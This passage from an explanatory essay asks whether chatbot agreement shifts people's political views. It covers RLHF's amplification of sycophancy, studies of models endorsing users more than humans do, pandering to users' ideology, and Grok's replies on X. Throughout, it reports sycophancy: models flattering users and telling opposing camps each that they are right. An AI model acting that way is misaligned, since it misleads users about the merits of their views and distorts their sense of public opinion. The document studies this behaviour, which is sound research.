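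Extra time to think is a less likely cause of the depolarization. It was no larger in tasks where people deliberated longer, and three minutes with the more sycophantic chatbot did not produce it. The ordinary chatbot also made people more accurate on tasks with a correct answer, so it did more than add noise to their decisions.

### What no experiment has isolated

None of these experiments tested a public reply that agrees with a post and says nothing new. The sycophantic chatbot without facts comes closest, but its instructions ruled out facts but still allowed arguments. The other chatbots added considerations, gave biased information, made a new argument in every round, or spoke for a party. All the chatbots talked to people in private, so no other readers saw the agreement, and nobody had defended a view in front of an audience beforehand.

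A closer test would start with people who have just posted an opinion on a forum. Some would get no reply, some a reply that only agrees, and others the same reply plus one argument they had not listed beforehand. Researchers would ask for their views privately, straight afterwards and again some weeks later. The second round matters because Kim and colleagues found that almost all the changes in how their participants saw the two parties had disappeared when they asked again at least four weeks later.

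## How does a chatbot's agreement differ from a human peer's?

A chatbot agrees more readily than most people do, and it may agree just as readily with someone on the other side. These differences matter little to the persuasive-arguments account, in which a good argument persuades whoever makes it, but they do matter to the social-comparison account, in which Dana has to learn where somebody like her stands. She can learn that from a chatbot's reply only if she treats the chatbot as a peer or doesn't know that a chatbot wrote the reply.

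### Why chatbots agree so often

Developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train chatbots to give answers people like. People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and developers then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score highly. If people tend to pick answers that agree with the user, the reward model learns to give agreement high scores.

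People do seem to prefer answers that match the user's beliefs. Sharma and colleagues found this tendency in comparisons from the AI company Anthropic, according to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026). *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces how such a bias passes from the comparisons to the reward model and then to the chatbot. According to a summary in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026), training makes the chatbot agree more often if its agreeing answers already tended to earn higher rewards.

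A simplified calculation shows how a slight preference can become a strong tendency. Suppose a chatbot agrees with half of all political posts before this training, and people pick the agreeing answer over an equally good one 55% of the time. In the standard mathematical model of RLHF,

odds of agreeing after training = odds before training × (0.55 / 0.45)^(1/β)

where β sets how strongly the training keeps the chatbot close to its original behaviour. If β is 0.1, the odds rise from 1:1 to about 7.4:1, and the chatbot now agrees 88% of the time. If people had no preference for agreement, the ratio in brackets would be 1 and the odds would stay the same.

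Researchers disagree about how easily developers can prevent this. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* argues that collecting more comparisons will not help, because a choice between two answers doesn't reveal whether the person found one better or merely more agreeable. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proposes changing the training to prevent agreement from increasing, while keeping the chatbot as close as possible to what ordinary training would produce. Developers can also withdraw a model that flatters too much, as OpenAI did with an update to GPT-4o in April 2025.

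### How much more often than people?

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared 11 language models with people who gave advice on personal problems. On average, the models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did, which seems to be a difference in percentage points. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time and the models roughly 87%, a difference of about 48 points.

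The researchers also used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and others vote on whether they were in the wrong. They selected only posts where the forum had voted against the poster, so the forum's rate of siding with the poster was 0% by design, though some individual commenters may have taken the poster's side. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

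The human advice in the study came from highly rated Reddit answers and professional columnists (Cheng et al., 2025 preprint). Dana's peers on a political forum might agree with her much more often than a columnist would. The study also measured approval of people's actions, not agreement with their political opinions, so the gap could be smaller for a post about the minimum wage.

A chatbot's frequent agreement does not in itself give Dana new arguments. It could still influence her through social comparison, because she would seem to have more supporters, but only if she didn't know how readily chatbots agree. If she knew, she would learn less from each agreeing reply.

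### Agreeing with both camps

A human peer who supports an $18 minimum wage will usually still support it when talking to an opponent. *AI Pandering* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots are as consistent. A separate language model played five political characters, from a progressive activist to a right-wing populist, who tried to persuade ChatGPT and Grok of their views on immigration, elections and vaccines. On immigration, a liberal character argued that immigrants benefit the economy, while the populist argued that mass immigration mainly benefits corporations and political elites.

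The chatbots adapted to the characters' ideology even though the characters did not state it. According to the abstract of *AI Pandering*, the chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60–90% of conversations. For one of the measures behind this result, the characters ended a conversation with a code word when they thought they had convinced the chatbot, so they might have counted a polite concession as a win. Bisbee and colleagues also describe their estimates as a ceiling, because the characters expressed their views more clearly and consistently than most real users would.

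The chatbots did not agree with everything. After the conversations, the researchers asked whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 presidential election. ChatGPT answered with a clear "no" about 60–70% of the time after talking to the most conservative character, and more than 85% of the time after talking to centrist or liberal ones. But when they asked whether vaccines do more harm than good, it said no almost every time, whichever character it had talked to.

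Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026), in *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, found much less agreement. They turned 5,376 debates from Debate.org into conversations with language models, keeping the arguments people had made. In their final replies, the models challenged the user 62.8% of the time, accepted the user's argument 20.7% of the time, and partly accepted it in most of the rest.

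The models were also more receptive to some users than others. In the Debate.org conversations, they ended up endorsing the arguments of 39.0% of left-wing users, 15.5% of right-wing users and 3.3% of those on the radical right. To test whether this was because the models already agreed with left-wing positions, the researchers also ran conversations in which simulated users from across the political spectrum defended the same positions. When the position was conservative, the models endorsed the arguments of 37.0% of left-wing users and 10.8% of radical-right users.

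That result may mean that the models favoured the reasons left-wing users gave, rather than left-wing users as such. The users defended the same position with different reasons, chosen to fit their values. For example, a left-wing user might oppose a tax increase because it burdens workers, and a right-wing user because the state takes too much.

Several differences between the studies could explain why Bisbee and colleagues found more agreement. Elbouanani and colleagues tested Qwen and Llama models, not ChatGPT or Grok. Their Debate.org users had also been arguing with one another, whereas the characters in Bisbee and colleagues' study kept trying to persuade the chatbot. When Elbouanani and colleagues had simulated left-wing users do the same, endorsement rose from 48.2% on the first turn to 81.9% on the fifth. A public reply to Dana's post would usually be more like a first turn.

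The leaning also depended on the models' training data. The researchers gave one small model extra training on political articles from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI. After training on Wikipedia, the model was 13.1 percentage points more likely to endorse left-wing users' arguments than right-wing users', but after training on Grokipedia, this gap disappeared. A chatbot can therefore have a political leaning without a settled position, since its developer can change the leaning and a persistent user can often overcome it.

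Under the persuasive-arguments account, none of this makes an argument less useful. If a chatbot tells Dana that better-paid staff stay longer, the point is just as new to her even if the chatbot would also help her neighbour argue against the wage rise. For the social-comparison account, the chatbot's willingness to help both of them is a serious problem, because Dana can learn little from its agreement about where it or anyone else stands.

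However, a chatbot can tell users what other people think. One form of pandering that Bisbee and colleagues looked for was "social proof", supporting a view by pointing out that others share it. If a chatbot told Dana that most shop workers want an $18 minimum wage, she might raise her estimate of her peers' support without treating the chatbot as a peer. The reply adds information that wasn't in her post, and it could also give her a new argument if she thinks popular support is a reason to favour the policy.

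### Does a chatbot count as a peer?

Cheng and colleagues tested whether it matters who people think is agreeing with them. They asked 801 people to imagine being in a conflict taken from a Reddit post, where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each participant read a reply that either supported or criticized what they had done. An AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had.

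Supportive replies made people feel more in the right than critical replies did, by about 1.5 points on a seven-point scale. Labelling the reply as human rather than chatbot made no significant difference to this effect, even though people trusted the supposed human more and rated the same advice as better. In a separate experiment with 804 people, how warm and human-like the reply sounded also made no significant difference.

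The persuasive-arguments account predicts this result if the replies gave reasons, because people received the same reasons under both labels. As in the dental-chair study, agreement seems to have an effect even when it does not come from a peer, so the social-comparison account may not be needed to explain it.

But a human stranger is not necessarily a peer. In Mackie and Cooper's experiment, the same recorded discussion influenced students much more when they thought the speakers belonged to their own group. Cheng and colleagues labelled the adviser only as human or AI, and the conflicts they used had no obvious political sides. Their study also had no neutral reply for comparison, so some of the difference may have arisen because criticism made people feel less in the right.

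People who saw the adviser as more objective were more affected by its support. Participants often described sycophantic chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest", even when the chatbots only echoed their views. In Festinger's terms, someone who considers a chatbot objective may treat it more like a physical test of her opinion than like a peer. Its agreement could then make her more confident without any social comparison.

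Harrison (2025) reports a Stanford study in which both Republicans and Democrats thought that popular AI models leaned left. A conservative might therefore be surprised when a chatbot agrees with him, while a liberal might expect it to agree with her.

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an experiment with 2,144 people in the United States. ChatGPT tried to correct participants' misconceptions about economic policy and was less persuasive when they saw it as politically biased. The argument-sum model could represent this as people giving less weight to its arguments. But ChatGPT was contradicting the participants, and people may be less suspicious of a biased source that agrees with them.

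### Chatbots that speak for a party, or in a group

Researchers can also assign a chatbot to a group. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, each chatbot represented one of the two main US parties, and the conversations changed both how people felt about the parties and where they thought each party's supporters stood. The gap between people's warmth toward one party and their warmth toward the other was 5.3 points smaller among those who heard agreement from the other party's chatbot than among those who heard it from their own party's. That difference was about 11% of the average gap before the conversation.

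A chatbot can therefore influence what people think about a real group, which makes it harder to dismiss social comparison just because a chatbot isn't human. But an ordinary chatbot does not introduce itself as a fellow Democrat or Republican, so Dana would have less reason to treat its agreement as a sign of what her own side thinks.

One effect in the study was still present at least four weeks later. People whose own-party chatbot had disagreed with them placed their party's supporters 3.9 points further from themselves than did people whose chatbot had agreed. Yet the two groups' own positions still did not differ significantly. The lasting change in how these participants saw their side was not enough to change their own views.

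Several agreeing chatbots might have more influence than one. Brauer and colleagues found some sign that the number of people someone hears from matters more than the number of statements. The persuasive-arguments account predicts a similar effect only if the chatbots offer different arguments, while the social-comparison account requires Dana to count each chatbot as a separate member of a relevant group. Five characters running on the same model are hardly independent, but separate names and faces might make them feel like a group.

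To isolate group pressure, an experiment has to keep the text the same and vary only how many agents deliver it. Five agents who each give Dana a different reason may persuade her because she has heard five reasons. If they instead divide up the text that one agent would have given her, any extra effect has to come from their number. Comparing agents that people believe are human with agents they know are AI would then show whether the pressure depends on thinking that real people agree.

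### Agreement under a human name

The problem of peer status mostly disappears when Marcus posts a chatbot's reply as his own. Dana sees a forum user with a name and a posting history, and she will probably not recognize the text as machine-written. *Grok in the Wild* (Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which people in a simulated social network correctly identified language models only about 42% of the time.

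Undisclosed chatbot replies can also make a view look more popular than it is. Suppose Dana posts in support of the wage rise and 100 people reply, 50 who support it and 50 who oppose it. If they all write their own replies, Dana sees an even split. If ten people from each side instead paste in replies from a chatbot that agrees with the post nine times out of ten, 18 of those 20 replies agree with Dana, so she sees 58 replies in favour and 42 against.

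If her neighbour posts that the wage rise would close half the shops on the street, the same 100 people would seem to agree with him by 58 to 42. Dana and her neighbour could each conclude that most of the forum agrees with them, although nobody has changed their mind. In the mistaken-norm version of social comparison, both would then feel able to state more extreme views.

The size of this effect depends on how many people use chatbots and whether they edit the replies. If 3 in 100 replies came from a chatbot, which is close to the estimate for Reddit in early 2023, Dana would see about 51% agreement instead of 50%. The effect could be larger on forums where people use chatbots more, or in a short thread where two or three replies make up most of what she reads.

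A chatbot can also make Marcus seem more committed than he is. Röttger and colleagues found that readers thought a person held more extreme views when a chatbot had written that person's paragraph. Dana might therefore see Marcus as a peer with a more extreme view than hers, as the one-upmanship and role-model versions require. If she found out that a chatbot had written his reply, she could infer much less about his view from it, but she could still learn a new argument from it.

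### When the chatbot replies under its own name

Labelled public replies are most common on X, where users can call xAI's chatbot Grok into a thread by tagging it. Mei and colleagues counted more than 7.1 million posts calling Grok in the last week of August 2025. When Dana posts an opinion, someone else may call Grok to challenge her, so these exchanges differ from the simple case in which a chatbot agrees with her.

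Most calls to Grok come after somebody has already posted. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) found that 79.8% of the calls in 169,137 exchanges were replies in existing threads. In a separate sample of 41,735 exchanges, Mei and colleagues found that 6% or 7% of calls were in the post that started the thread. The original poster can also call Grok later in the thread, so these figures don't measure how often the caller was somebody else.

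Other studies show more directly that people use Grok on posts they did not write. *'Grok, is this true?'* (2026) analysed 525 replies that tagged Grok under posts by Portuguese parties and their leaders before the 2025 election. Most were negative, and only 1% showed signs of a positive tone. *@Grok Is This True?*, which covers 1.67 million fact-check requests to Grok and another chatbot, Perplexity, found that both Democrats and Republicans were more likely to question posts by Republicans. Many Democrats were therefore asking a chatbot to check the other side's posts.

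People who ask Grok to verify a post do not always get the answer they want. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, studied posts that users had asked Grok to verify. Where Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% of the posts true and 48.6% false. Leaving out requests that seemed to mock the poster rather than ask a sincere question raised the share judged true only slightly, to 53.2%.

Mei and colleagues saw little sycophancy in the public exchanges. Grok often defended its answer when users objected, although it apologized and changed its position when it found a mistake. Bisbee and colleagues found that Grok pandered, which seems to conflict with this observation, but they studied how it responds to someone who spends a whole conversation trying to win it over, a different task from checking a claim in public. Mei and colleagues also relied on reading the exchanges and did not measure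 how often Grok agreed with users.

In about 19% of the exchanges, a user sought Grok's support for their own argument, often with a question that began with a phrase such as "isn't it the case that". Suppose a critic replies to Dana, "Grok, isn't it true that higher wages mean fewer jobs?" If Grok agrees with the critic, it is sycophantic towards him but disagrees with her. The persuasive-arguments account predicts that Dana's view will become milder if the reply contains an opposing argument that is new to her and that she accepts.

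A chatbot's reply may reach few people besides the user. In Mei and colleagues' sample, half of Grok's replies had 20 or fewer views after 48 hours, while the posts that started the threads had a median of 39,304. Bobek and colleagues found a median of 44 views for Grok's replies. Even if readers treated a labelled chatbot as another supporter, most would not see its reply.

People who see Grok's replies do not seem to treat it quite like a person. In *@GROKSET*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) used a collection of 1.1 million posts to compare Grok's posts with human replies in the same threads, and found that Grok's received about 8% fewer likes and 38% fewer replies. They conclude that Grok has failed to gain the status of a social peer. But Grok's posts may also get fewer replies because people have less to say to a factual answer than to an opinion, whoever writes it.

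People also seem less inclined to attack Grok than to attack each other. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) examined 100 replies that corrected misinformation. Of the corrections people made themselves, 72% drew at least one personal attack within a day, while none of those made through Grok did. The study was small and observational, and the people who called Grok may have been correcting less hostile users.

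Some people may see a labelled chatbot as belonging to their political side or the other, even if they do not see it as a person. Republicans were much more likely than Democrats to ask Grok for fact-checks, while the opposite was true of Perplexity. *@Grok Is This True?* reports an experiment with 1,592 people in which Republicans and Democrats responded differently to Grok's fact-checks when they knew Grok had written them. Perplexity's fact-checks did not produce this split.

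The table compares how far an agreeing reply from each source could meet the conditions of the two accounts.

| What the account needs | Human peer | Labelled chatbot | Undisclosed LLM-assisted comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Persuasive arguments:** an argument new to Dana | Often, because peers have reasons of their own | Only if the reply does more than echo her post | Only if the chatbot or Marcus adds something |
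| **Persuasive arguments:** Dana accepts the argument | Depends on the argument and her trust in the peer | Depends on the argument and whether she thinks the chatbot is biased | Depends on the argument and her trust in Marcus |
| **Social comparison:** a comparable source | Yes, if similar in ways that matter to the issue | Doubtful, though a party identity may help | Yes, if Marcus seems similar to her |
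| **Social comparison:** a position of the source's own | Usually | Weak, because it may also agree with her opponents | Seems so, but Marcus may not hold the view |
| **Social comparison:** a valued direction | Depends on Dana and her group | Depends on Dana and her group | Depends on Dana and her group |
| **Social comparison:** a surprise about where peers stand | Yes, if she expected less support | Unlikely, unless it describes or represents her peers | Yes, if she counts Marcus as an unexpected supporter |
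| **Role-model version:** a peer who goes further than Dana | Yes, if the peer's view is more extreme | Unlikely, even if its reply goes further | Yes, if the chatbot exaggerates her view |
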